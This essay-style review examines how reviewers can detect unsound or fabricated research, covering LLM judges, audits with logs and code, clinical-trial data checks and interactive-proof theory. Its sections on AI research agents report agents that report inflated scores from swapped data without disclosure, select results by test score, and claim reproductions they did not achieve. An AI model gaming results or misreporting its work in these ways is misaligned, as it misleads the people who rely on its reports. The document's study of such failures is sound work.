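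Not sharing logs is also weaker evidence of unsound work when honest teams have reasons not to share. Suppose that 80 of 100 teams have done sound work, and that sound teams share their logs whenever they can while unsound teams never do. If 72 of the sound teams can share, the teams that don't share include eight sound ones and 20 unsound ones, so not sharing lowers the probability that a team's work is sound from 80% to 29%. If only 40 can share, because the others work with patient records or an employer's code, the teams that don't share include 40 sound ones and the same 20 unsound ones, so the probability falls only to 67%.

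Refusing to share data is stronger evidence against a study in a field where nearly everyone shares. Surgisphere's refusal to hand over its data was evidence against the study, but a genuine company with strict contracts might also have refused. Only 40% of machine-learning papers at the four security conferences came with artifacts, so a reviewer can infer little about any one paper from their absence.

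Grossman also considers quality that nobody can check directly, such as how well a factory built a car. Buyers can later see whether the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty. In research, an author could similarly promise to pay, or to give up a prize or grant, if a replication fails. Such a promise would cost authors more if their work is unsound, as Spence's condition requires. But sound studies sometimes fail to replicate by chance, and somebody has to pay for the replication.

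### Questions and rebuttals

Many journals and conferences let authors answer the reviewers before a decision. If a reviewer asked how many runs a team had done, an honest team that had done 20 would say so, but a team that wanted to hide 19 of them would say "one", which takes no extra work.

The replies are part of the text, so the limit still holds, however many questions the reviewer asks. The probability of any particular exchange is a product:

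P(manuscript) × P(first question) × P(first answer) × P(second question) × …

where each probability depends on everything said so far. The reviewer chooses each question on the basis of the text to date, so each question is equally likely in both worlds. If the author of unsound work gives each answer with the same probability as a sound team would at that point, all the answers match too. The whole exchange is then equally likely in both worlds, and D remains 0.

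That requires a perfect liar. Suppose instead that the manuscripts are indistinguishable but each answer's distribution can differ from a sound team's by a distance of up to ε, given the conversation so far. After m questions, the distances can add up, but only to

D ≤ mε

With ε = 0.01 and 20 questions, D is at most 0.2 and balanced accuracy is at most 0.6. Long questioning can therefore expose an author who forgets an earlier answer. It is less likely to expose one who uses an LLM to draft each reply with the whole exchange available.

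A reviewer's questions may even help a forger. A reviewer who asks for a comparison with another method, or for results on a second dataset, tells the author what a sound paper would have contained. A forger can make up the results and reply the same evening, whereas an honest team has to run the experiment, perhaps within a few days.

A reviewer learns more by asking for something that can be checked. For example, the reviewer could send the team 200 new images, withhold the correct labels, and ask for the method's predictions. The predictions would be new evidence about the method, so the reviewer would no longer be judging from the text alone. Even this test would not reveal how many runs the team did to get the published score.

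Better-organised text has the same weakness as a rebuttal. Ma proposes that authors supplement each paper with a "blueprint", a graph that links the argument's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions. Reviewers could inspect each step separately instead of reconstructing the argument from prose. This could reduce the capability gap, especially for the broken reasoning that AI reviewers often miss. But the author writes the entries marked as evidence, and an LLM could fill them in for an experiment that nobody ran. Ma presents blueprints as a way to make inspection easier and does not claim that they certify a result.

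### Ideas that someone tried and ideas that nobody tried

The October 2026 study by Li and Chen shows how text can appeal to an LLM judge without any work behind it. The study took 26 ideas that their authors had carried out and paired each with an untested rewrite. An LLM wrote each rewrite from the same starting idea in one attempt, without tools or experiments. Li and Chen counted a judge's preference only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two versions.

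| Criterion | Preferred the authors' version | Preferred the rewrite | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Novelty, with literature search | 13 | 9 | 4 |

The oddest result is in the feasibility row, where the judge preferred the untested rewrite twice as often as the authors' version, even though the authors' version had already been carried out and so was certainly feasible. With so few pairs, that difference is not statistically significant. The overall result is also uncertain. The judge chose the rewrite in 43% of the 23 pairs with a consistent verdict (95% confidence interval 26% to 63%).

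The texts were also unlike real manuscripts. The LLM that wrote the rewrites had also prepared the authors' versions from their papers' abstracts, putting them in a fixed format and removing the results. The judge therefore never saw the results, which are the part of a paper most likely to show that the work was done. Restoring the real results would make the test easier, but it still wouldn't test for forgery, because a forger would have invented results for the rewrites too. The rewrites may also have benefited from their length, since they averaged 641 words against 504 for the authors' versions and LLM judges tend to favour longer texts. But the judge was a newer model that may have been trained on some of the authors' papers, which would have helped the authors' versions.

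Li and Chen then had a judge pick out the claims of novelty in each version and search the literature for earlier work on them. The authors' lead on novelty shrank (last row of the table). Among the pairs that both judges decided, four verdicts changed, all in favour of the rewrite, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

The judge's explanations suggest why searching did not help. The authors made specific claims in a crowded field, so the search found similar recent work. Several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match any paper, and the judge let them pass. In a smaller pilot with three starting ideas, a text-only judge similarly counted an idea's own citations against it and gave novelty points to bolder claims that nobody had checked. Authors who wrote for such a judge would learn to cite less and keep their claims vague.

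Li and Chen recommend that a judge record a claim with no match in the literature as unsupported rather than unrefuted. Similarly, Grossman's buyers give no credit for apples that the seller has not guaranteed. Li and Chen's rule would remove the reward for vagueness, but it would also mark genuinely new claims as unsupported, because a search finds no match for them either.

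## How much do code, logs and data add?

Researchers can measure what code and logs add by giving the same judge the same papers with and without them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) did this with papers by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that carry out whole research projects. The AI Scientist v2 is a successor to the Sakana system that made up some of its results. Such systems suit the test because they log their work as they go, so a judge can compare the paper with the logs.

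### Two AI systems and an invented task

Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have been in any language model's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. For example, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The AI system has to devise a method that learns the rule from examples, test it, and write a paper about it. The researchers looked for four failures.

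One failure is choosing benchmarks (the datasets used to test a method) that make the method look good. The researchers listed 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names and asked each AI system to choose four. When the list also gave the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices fell in the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when the list gave no scores. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets, and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

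Another problem is data leakage. To catch a system that trained on the test data, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had trained on the flipped labels. Neither system had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated. Its papers sometimes left this out. Agent Laboratory made a similar swap in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. When a paper doesn't mention the swap, a reader might question a perfect score but cannot tell that it comes from different data.

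To test whether the systems misused metrics, the researchers supplied two equally valid accuracy measures and added label errors that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently reported the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported something else instead of either.

The fourth failure, post-hoc selection, is trying several versions and reporting the one with the best test score. Both systems rate their own candidate projects and carry the winner forward. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. (Validation data are the part set aside for making such choices.) They then reversed only the test scores, so a system that ignored those scores would have chosen as before. The AI Scientist v2 had picked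 the top candidate in 82% of 200 trials and the bottom one in none. After the reversal, it picked the former top candidate in 31.5% and the former bottom one in 49%. Agent Laboratory's rate of picking the original top candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. World B can arise in this way without anyone intending it, with selection among five candidates instead of 20 runs.

### The same auditor with and without the logs

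For each failure, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half with the failure and half without. They explained to an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, how to recognise the failure and asked whether each project had it. In one condition the model received only the paper, and in the other it also received the logs and code.

| Failure | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | Paper alone: accuracy | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms | With logs and code: accuracy |
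|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 57.5% | 87% | 42% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 45.5% | 83% | 22% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 49.0% | 76% | 29% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 53.5% | 67% | 27% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

F1, a score that falls with both missed flaws and false alarms, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Because half of the projects were flawed, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed projects caught and the share of the others passed. A reader can therefore check the table. For post-hoc selection from the paper alone, the auditor caught 32% of the flawed projects and passed 75% of the others, which average to the printed 53.5%. In another row, the auditor caught 83% with 22% false alarms, which gives 80.5% rather than the printed 80.0%,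 a difference too small to matter.

The rate for each failure is based on 100 projects and is uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way. Benchmark selection is the only failure for which detection from the paper alone looks better than guessing, and the difference is small. It may be detectable because a paper names the benchmarks it used.

The improvement from logs and code is too large to be due to chance, although Luo and colleagues overstate the evidence for it. They report p < 10⁻⁷ for all four failures, using Fisher's exact test, but their printed accuracies support that figure only for data leakage. For benchmark selection, those accuracies give a p-value of about 0.002.

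The rows for leakage and metric misuse have a bigger problem. These flaws were rare or absent in the systems' output, so the researchers inserted them by hand. They describe changing the code and logs to create leakage, but mention no change to the paper. If the paper stayed the same, the flawed and clean versions had identical text, and no reader of the text could have beaten 50% accuracy. In that case, the two rows show that some flaws can't be detected from the text, but not how often that is true of real flaws. For benchmark selection and post-hoc selection, which occurred naturally, accuracy rose by 15 and 16.5 points, about half the gain for leakage.

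The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a small model from 2025. A stronger model might find clues in the papers that it missed, so 51% is not an upper limit for readers of the text. A stronger model might also make better use of the logs, which list the discarded candidates. Even with the logs, the auditor missed a third of the cases of post-hoc selection. The auditor was also told which failure to look for, whereas an ordinary reviewer has to think of it first.

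### What does a flag mean for one paper?

An editor who receives a flag wants to know how likely the paper is to have the flaw. Suppose 200 of 1,000 submissions involve post-hoc selection, a prior of 20%, and the auditor performs as it did in the test.

From the paper alone, it flags 32% of the 200 flawed papers and 25% of the 800 others:

64 / (64 + 200) ≈ 24%

With logs and code, it flags 67% and 27%:

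134 / (134 + 216) ≈ 38%

A flag for post-hoc selection based on the paper alone therefore raises the probability of that flaw from 20% to 24%, and the test was too small to show that this increase is real. A flag based on logs and code roughly doubles the initial probability. For data leakage, the auditor's best category, a prior of 20% would rise to 49%. A paper that is not flagged for post-hoc selection still has an 18% probability of having the flaw if the auditor saw only the paper, and 10% if it saw the logs and code.

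A flag alone would not justify rejecting a paper, because most of the flags are false. Flags are more useful for choosing which papers to check. The 350 papers flagged using logs and code include 134 of the 200 flawed ones, while a random 350 would include about 70. The 264 papers flagged from the text alone include 64 flawed ones, while a random 264 would include about 53.

### Spreadsheets from clinical trials

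A human reader with the underlying data can do far better than this. For *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), John Carlisle, an editor of that journal, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements.

He counted data as false if he found impossible values, wrong calculations, or material copied from other papers or from elsewhere in the same spreadsheet. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough to force a retraction. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet (44%) and in six of the 373 without one (2%). He classed 26% of the trials with a spreadsheet as zombies and 1% of those without.

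These groups are not directly comparable, because Carlisle asked for data more often from suspect trials. Until early 2019, he requested a spreadsheet only if he was suspicious of a trial, for example because of copied text, incredible results or earlier false data from the same authors. But only 16 of the 153 requests date from that period. After it, the journal requested data with every trial from seven countries with many submissions, including China, South Korea, India, Japan and Egypt.

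Carlisle found false data in eight of the 16 earlier spreadsheets (50%) and 59 of the 137 later ones (43%). The earlier trials, which he had suspected largely from reading the manuscripts, were therefore only slightly more likely to contain false data than the later ones, whose spreadsheets were requested routinely, though 16 trials is a small sample.

The countries might still differ from the rest of the world. Carlisle's breakdown can be used to compare trials without a spreadsheet from before the March 2019 policy change with trials that had one afterwards, within each of the five countries that contributed the most trials.

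| Country | False data found without a spreadsheet, before the change | False data found with a spreadsheet, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0 of 39 | 22 of 48 |
| South Korea | 1 of 59 | 5 of 20 |
| India | 1 of 27 | 7 of 13 |
| Japan | 0 of 19 | 2 of 11 |
| Egypt | 3 of 22 | 7 of 7 |
| All five | 5 of 166 (3%) | 43 of 99 (43%) |

His breakdown and his text differ by a trial or two. The left column leaves out the trials that had aroused suspicion, so it understates the rate of false data. Adding them back gives 12 of 179, or 7%. Most of the difference comes from the spreadsheets, unless data fabrication by Chinese anaesthetists rose sharply in the spring of 2019. If the true rate stayed the same, an experienced reader working from the manuscript alone noticed about one case in 14.

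A manuscript typically reports five baseline measurements, such as age and weight, as ten averages with their standard deviations, whereas the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, sorted the columns, and searched for repeated sequences. He also used a statistical test to check whether the groups' averages in each manuscript were more alike or more different than random assignment would make them. Of the trials with false data, 84% looked unremarkable on that test.

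Three zombie trials could be detected from their text. One reported 32 proportions, all with even numerators. In another, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong, and a third contained graphs and other data copied from a published paper.

The study's obvious weakness, as Carlisle says himself, is that the verdicts are one man's opinion. He knew where each trial came from and whether he had its data, and nobody established independently which trials were false. Some of the errors may have been honest. He also missed cases. In one trial, he noticed only at the fourth revision that the spreadsheet repeated sequences of numbers, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. He spent more than 24 hours on another spreadsheet.

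The journal has since widened its requests. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months in which the journal asked for patient data and statistical code from every trial it sent to reviewers.

### Does the code match the paper?

Reading code can show that researchers did something other than what their paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 such discrepancies from complaints on GitHub and reports of attempts to reproduce papers, and added 543 artificial ones. In one real case, a paper describes adjusting a neural network with two sets of learned numbers, but the code first squeezes all of those numbers into the range from 0 to 1, a step nobody could discover from the paper.

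Each of 22 models received every paper with its code and listed the discrepancies between them. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. Most of these finds depended on having the code, because a reader with only the manuscript could do no more than guess at them.

The models raised few false alarms. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked every complaint about 20 papers by hand and added the correct ones to the known discrepancies, for a total of 129. 88% of GPT-5's complaints were correct, and it found 51% of the 129 discrepancies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct in 95% of its complaints and found 41%. A complaint from such a model therefore deserves an answer from the authors, but the absence of complaints is only weak evidence that code and paper agree.

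The models did best when the paper described a step that the code lacked, and worst when the code contained an important step that the paper did not mention. Baumgärtner and Gurevych plausibly suggest that a model can treat the paper as a checklist and look for each item in the code. The code is a poor checklist for the paper, because any program contains hundreds of details that a paper may properly leave out. Yet an unmentioned step is the kind of fact a reviewer needs the code to find. Long programs also lowered the detection rate, so a large code release helps an AI reviewer less than its size suggests.

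### Running the code

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built *FactReview*, a reviewing system based on GPT-5.5 that extracts a paper's claims, checks them against the literature and the code, and runs the code where it can. They tested it on 300 papers in which annotators had labelled claims as supported, flawed, questionable or impossible to verify. FactReview correctly labelled 79.2% of the claims and accepted 6.8% of the flawed or questionable ones as supported. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, accepted 15.3% with the same budget, and a single call to GPT-5.5 accepted 29.6%.

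Very little of this improvement came from running code. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code. For 14 of those, the system completed at least one experiment, and for eight it obtained a result that tested a claim. On the 28 papers, switching off execution raised the share of bad claims accepted from 6.5% to 8.0%. Over all 300 papers, switching off the check of experimental design, which relies on reading, raised that share from 6.8% to 12.7%. The annotators worked from a list of claims that FactReview's own software had proposed, which may favour the system.

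Still, one of the successful runs produced evidence against a paper's claim that users could control the look of a generated 3D city by typing a description. FactReview ran the program on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district". Both times, the program passed the same description to the part that draws the scene, so the user's words made no difference in that test. GPT-5.5, given the paper and the code's documentation in a single call, had labelled the claim as supported.

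In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) set AI agents the harder task of reproducing one central result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The agents had the paper, any materials released with it, and ample computing time. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the code, data and trained model were all available. The best rate was 27% when the trained model was missing and the agent had to repeat the training, and 15% when there was no code.

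These rates come from four agents that each tried every paper once. None used a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so today's best systems might do considerably better. The failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, which suggests that they failed more because of the agents than because of the hardware.

A failed reproduction by such an agent says little about the paper. Suppose 80% of papers are sound, and the agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the unsound ones. After a failure, the probability that the paper is sound is

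0.8 × 0.59 / (0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2) ≈ 70%

In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully and still did not reproduce the published number. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent, the hardware, the random seed or the paper was at fault, because no human repeated the experiments on the same machines.

The agents' own reports also need checking. The agents claimed 128 successes, but an LLM auditor that traced each number back to the run behind it confirmed 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 and achieved ten. In nine attempts, the main failure was that the agent had copied a number from the authors' files instead of producing it. When an AI reviewer writes "we reproduced the main result", the editor is again reading a description of work they did not see.

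### How often is there code that runs?

Artifacts help only if authors provide them and they work. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues tried to run the artifacts that came with 40% of the machine-learning papers at the four security conferences. This took over eight person-years, according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). By Keita and Homan's summary, 44% of the artifacts ran, so a reader could get working code for about 18% of the papers. Conferences had meanwhile set up committees to inspect artifacts, but these made no statistically significant difference to how many papers had artifacts or how many artifacts worked.

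The results look better when authors volunteer their work for inspection. USENIX Security, one of those four conferences, reports that 140 of its 442 papers in 2023 earned at least one badge for their artifacts. Independent evaluators reproduced the main claims of 96 of these papers, or 22% of all 442.

Machine-learning authors seem to share more. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI classifier to check 687 NeurIPS papers from 2025 for shared materials, and found code and data for 77%, including the trained model for 33%. The classifier checked whether the files were accessible, not whether they worked. Code sharing may now be declining. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, measured the share of papers with public code at five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. It had risen for years but fell at all five in 2025.

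### When everything checks out

Suppose the team in world B publishes its code, data and trained model. The trained model is the best of the 20, so anyone who tests it will get 94.1%. Anyone who repeats the training with the published seed will probably get about the same. An evaluator could honestly award the team a badge for reproduced results even though the new method is no better than the baseline. A new seed would probably give a lower score, but an evaluator who only has to confirm the reported score has no reason to try one.

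Working code may not have produced the published number. Keita and Homan point out that artifact inspection checks whether code can produce results, while the numbers in the paper may come from a different, more favourable run or from no run at all.

Logs are supposed to fill this gap, but the authors usually keep them. Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to submit logs, their method's raw outputs and the scoring script, so that a reviewer can recompute the printed numbers. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. The check takes little time and would catch many honest mistakes in scoring and copying. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that authors could forge the outputs, and that logs do not rule out leakage or a manipulated dataset. They also describe authors who keep the best of several training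 attempts or drop difficult test cases. If the authors release only the finished model, a reviewer can hardly tell what data went into it.

Patient data have the same weakness. Carlisle caught forgers who had copied blocks of rows. A forger who draws every value from a sensible statistical model leaves no copied blocks, and the spreadsheet cannot show whether the patients existed.

Faking consistent records takes more work than faking a table, so asking for them probably deters some people. But the extra work may be small for anyone who starts with real code. To create examples of leakage for their test, Luo and colleagues edited clean code so that the training data included the test data, then changed the logs to match. An author whose code has a leak could make the reverse edit before submitting. The reviewer would then receive correct code and matching logs, but the numbers in the paper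 would have come from another version of the program.

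## How little outside evidence is enough?

Authors supply their own code, logs and data, so a determined forger can make all of it agree with the paper. No reviewer, however clever, can rule this out without evidence that the author does not control, but even a small amount of such evidence can help a lot.

### Questions without samples

Computer scientists study this problem as a conversation between a prover, who knows everything about some data but may lie, and a verifier, who wants to know whether the data have a certain property. In *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, Chiesa and Gur (2017) set two requirements. If the data have the property, an honest prover must be able to make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. If the data are far from having it, measured by total variation distance, the verifier must accept with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover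 says.

Their verifier can draw random samples from the data. Without samples, no verifier can meet both requirements. Suppose dataset X has the property and dataset Y is far from having it. A prover who holds Y can pretend to hold X, giving every answer that an honest prover with X would give. As in a rebuttal by a perfect liar, every possible conversation is then equally likely in both cases, so

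P(accept when the data are Y) = P(accept when the data are X) ≥ 2/3

and the verifier breaks the second requirement.

In an ordinary interactive proof, a prover can convince a verifier, through conversation alone, of the result of a computation that the verifier could never repeat. But that verifier has the input to the computation, and a reviewer of an empirical paper does not. Making the author lock the data in a sealed digital file before the questions start would prevent later changes, but the author may already have invented the data.

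Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, call a verifier without samples the "Holy Grail" and leave it to future work. One of their ideas is a verifier that has samples only some of the time and asks questions that don't reveal when it does. A prover who loses something if caught lying would then do best to answer honestly every time. The average number of samples could become very small, but a prover who knew the verifier never had any could lie freely.

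### 4,200 fresh cases

In the example with the 20 training runs, the paper reports 94.1% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the baseline. Suppose the team releases its trained model, and a reviewer collects new cases, has them labelled, and counts the model's mistakes. A single case provides almost no evidence, because the model gets it right with probability 0.941 if the claim is true and 0.930 if the model is no better than the baseline. The distance D between the two is only 0.011.

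The reviewer might want to reject a true claim at most 5% of the time and to catch a true accuracy of 93.0% at least 90% of the time. A bell curve exceeds its mean by 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time and by 1.282 standard deviations 10% of the time, which gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.941 × 0.059) + 1.282 × √(0.930 × 0.070)) / 0.011]² ≈ 4,220

With 4,220 cases, the reviewer expects about 249 mistakes if the claim is true and 295 if the model only matches the baseline, and should reject the claim if the model makes 275 or more. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between claimed and actual accuracy. The reviewer would need only about 250 cases to detect an accuracy inflated by five points, but nearly 20,000 to detect one inflated by half a point.

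This test exposes world B only if the best of the 20 runs scored well by chance on the particular cases in the original test set. Its accuracy will then fall to about 93.0% on new cases. If that seed instead produced a better model, the model will score about 94.1% again and pass, even though the method is on average no better than the baseline.

To test the method, the reviewer has to repeat the training with new seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as before, the same error limits require

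[(1.645 + 1.282) × 0.6 / 1.1]² ≈ 2.5

or three new runs. That is easy for a small model and may be unaffordable for a large one.

Neither test shows how many runs the team left out. An average of 93.0% would be consistent with the team making 20 runs and reporting the best, or making one run and getting lucky. Passing a test also doesn't show that the team ran anything, because someone could have made up 94.1% and guessed well. New evidence can show that a claim is true without showing that the team obtained its results as described, and a sound paper requires both.

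### Questions whose answers the verifier knows

A verifier with a few samples can ask questions whose answers it already knows. One of Chiesa and Gur's protocols checks whether a dataset contains no two neighbouring values. It could check, for example, a hospital registry's claim that it never issued two consecutive patient numbers.

1. The verifier draws a random patient from the registry, say number 4,512.
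2. It secretly tosses a coin and sends the registry's owner either 4,512 or 4,513.
3. The owner has to say which number the verifier drew.

If the claim is true, the owner can always answer correctly. An owner who receives 4,513 sees that no patient has this number and concludes that the verifier added one. But if both numbers are in use and equally common, the owner can only guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

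The number of samples a verifier needs depends on how much of the data violates the claim, not on the size of the registry. Without the owner's help, that number would grow roughly with the square root of the number of possible values, to about 1,000 for a registry with a million possible values.

This works because the verifier keeps the original number secret. A reviewer who asks an author how many runs there were has no such secret to check the reply against, so the author can safely give any plausible number.

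A written document helps much less than a conversation. Chiesa and Gur prove that the document's length in bits times the number of samples must be at least roughly the number of samples needed without a document. Because the samples don't depend on what the document says, a verifier without the document could take one set of samples, larger in proportion to the document's length, and try every possible document of that length on it.

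For some claims, no document reduces the number of samples a verifier needs. Suppose an author claims that the data are uniform, meaning that every possible value is equally common. Only one distribution fits this description, so the verifier could write the honest author's proof itself and learns nothing from reading it. With a million possible values, the verifier still needs about 1,000 samples. With far fewer, it would probably see no value twice, even if half of the values never occurred in the data.

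### What a prover can save

Canonne and colleagues found that the opposite claim is much easier to check. To show that data are far from uniform, the verifier secretly tosses a coin and sends the prover either a value from the data or a value picked uniformly at random. The prover has to guess which it is. The best possible guesser is right with probability

(1 + D)/2

where D is the total variation distance between the data and the uniform distribution. If D is 0.9, an honest prover is right 95% of the time, and if D is 0.1, no prover can be right more than 55% of the time. A verifier that plays 20 rounds and demands at least 16 correct answers will accept the true claim more than 99% of the time and the false one less than 2% of the time.

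The same trick works with several provers. If two companies each know only their own dataset and want to convince a buyer that the datasets are very different, the buyer again needs only a fixed number of samples. But questioning several provers does not reduce the number of samples needed to confirm that data are uniform, because the verifier could still work out every honest answer without them.

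*Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) covers a much wider range of claims. In its example, Alice has a few samples, and Bob says he has done a sophisticated analysis of the whole distribution. Alice asks Bob many questions about the data, mixing in some whose answers she knows from her samples. The protocol forces a dishonest Bob to lie in many places. He does not know which questions Alice can check, so he will probably lie on some of those too.

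Earlier work by the same researchers dealt with properties that stay the same when the values are renamed, such as the number of distinct values. As Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, a verifier working alone needs nearly N samples, where N is the number of possible values, but only about √N with a prover. The table gives rough sample counts for a million possible values, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

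| Claim about the data | Samples without a prover | Samples with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| They are uniform | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| They are far from uniform | 1,000,000 | A fixed number |
| Two datasets are very different | 10,000 | A fixed number |
| They contain a stated number of distinct values | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Almost any property that a simple enough program can check | Up to 1,000,000 | 480,000 |

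The last row comes from Herman and Rothblum's general protocol, which needs about N^(18/19) samples. This is an advance in theory, but it would cut a reviewer's work only by about half, and the omitted factors could easily cancel that reduction. The honest prover also needs nearly N samples.

Better access to the data can help more than a better protocol. Biswas, Bun and colleagues studied verifiers that can request samples from a chosen part of the data, such as patients over 80. According to Du and colleagues, the number of samples needed with this access grows only as a power of the logarithm of N.

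Protecting the privacy of its samples can make a verifier's job harder. If the samples are patient records, the verifier's questions to an untrusted author may reveal some of them. Du and colleagues prove that, under a very strict privacy guarantee, secret questions are no more useful than public ones in protocols with one question and one answer.

### Checking a trained model

Fresh cases can show how accurate a model is. It is harder to check a claim that no other model of the same type would do better, since the obvious way is to train one from scratch. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification for this purpose ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, describe the goal. With high probability, the verifier must end up with a model whose error is at most

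α × (the lowest error of any model of that type) + ε

or else reject, even if the prover lies.

Checking can take much less data than learning. Gur and colleagues consider models that use only k of the available inputs. Their verifier needs on the order of 2^k random examples, however many inputs are available. If a disease could be predicted from five genetic markers, the number of examples would be some multiple of 32, whether there were 100 candidate markers or 20,000. But the result assumes two things that would not be true of real patients: that every combination of markers is equally common, and that the prover can look up the outcome for any combination.

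Verification can require a lot of outside evidence. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) study verifiers that query averages over the data, such as a model's average error. They prove that, for a broad class of protocols, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the square root of the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is.

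Ngo and Kim also remove the need for the learner and reader to interact. Many learning methods run a series of queries on the data, each depending on the previous answers. The learner publishes the model with a certificate listing the answers. Any reader can replay the method with those answers to recover the queries, then check all the answers at once against their own data. If the certificate passes, the model is very likely to be valid for that reader's population, even if the learner's data came from a different population.

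The learner needs a number of samples that grows with √k for k questions, because choosing questions based on earlier answers can fit them to chance patterns in one dataset. The reader's data played no part in choosing the questions, so the reader needs only a number that grows with log k. For 10,000 questions, the reader needs about a tenth as many samples as the learner, ignoring constants. The certificate shows only that the published answers are correct, not that the learner ever had any data.

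The most useful result for the example with 94.1% accuracy comes from *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), which separates collecting a case from judging the model's answer. If the cases are medical scans, collecting them may be cheap while paying a specialist to read them is expensive. In the paper's simplest protocol, the reviewer sends the author a large set of fresh cases, the author states which ones the model got right, and the reviewer checks a random selection.

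Suppose the model's true accuracy is 93.0%, so it makes about 295 mistakes on 4,220 scans. To report only 249 mistakes, as the claim implies, the author must hide 46. A reviewer who has a specialist read about 210 of the scans has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the hidden mistakes. A more cautious author could hide just 21, enough to get below the limit of 275. The reviewer would then need to have about 440 scans checked, which is still far fewer than 4,220.

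More generally, if the claimed and true accuracies differ by g, the reviewer needs on the order of 1/g² fresh cases but only about 1/g judgments. Couteau and colleagues prove that no conversation with the author can reduce the number of cases below the order of 1/g², unless the accuracies are close to 0 or 100%.

Honest specialists may also disagree about some scans, so one mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the author lied. Another of the paper's protocols allows for this if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. For that protocol to work with a gap of 1.1 points, the author's and the reviewer's specialists could disagree on at most about one scan in 180, which seems unrealistic for difficult cases.

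### Samples from the right population

All these results assume that the verifier's samples come from the population the claim is about. If two populations have total variation distance D, a model's accuracy on them can differ by as much as D. A distance of 0.011 between the author's patients and the reviewer's could therefore make a correctly reported accuracy of 94.1% look like 93.0%, or hide an inflated score.

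The author must not choose the samples. If a reviewer had asked Surgisphere for 300 random patient records, the company could have picked them or made them up, and the reviewer would have been no better off than with no samples. The records had to come from the hospitals. The model must also be final before the reviewer collects the cases, because otherwise the author might train it on those cases.

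Artificial data avoid some of these problems. Couteau and colleagues describe an audit in which a public program generates the cases from a random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as a lottery result. The author evaluates the model once, and any number of reviewers can check the result with about 1/g cases each, rather than 1/g². But this establishes the model's accuracy on the generated cases, which carries over to real patients only if the cases closely resemble them. The protocol does not check that resemblance.

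Many hidden facts can't be checked by sampling. For example, a reviewer can't draw a fresh sample of the runs a team made last March. The reviewer can check those runs only if somebody kept a record at the time, and that record is convincing only if the author could not have edited it.

### A signed record of the run

An attestation is a signed record, made by a party other than the author, that ties reported numbers to a computation that was run. Keita and Homan want computer science conferences to require attestations, and they list six properties that any attestation system must have.

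- The program that observes the computation must not change it.
- The program must never see the dataset.
- The record must link the reported numbers to a particular run, with hardware activity that fits the claimed work.
- Any later change to the record must invalidate the signature.
- The author must not hold the key that makes the signature.
- Anyone must be able to check the signature without trusting the author.

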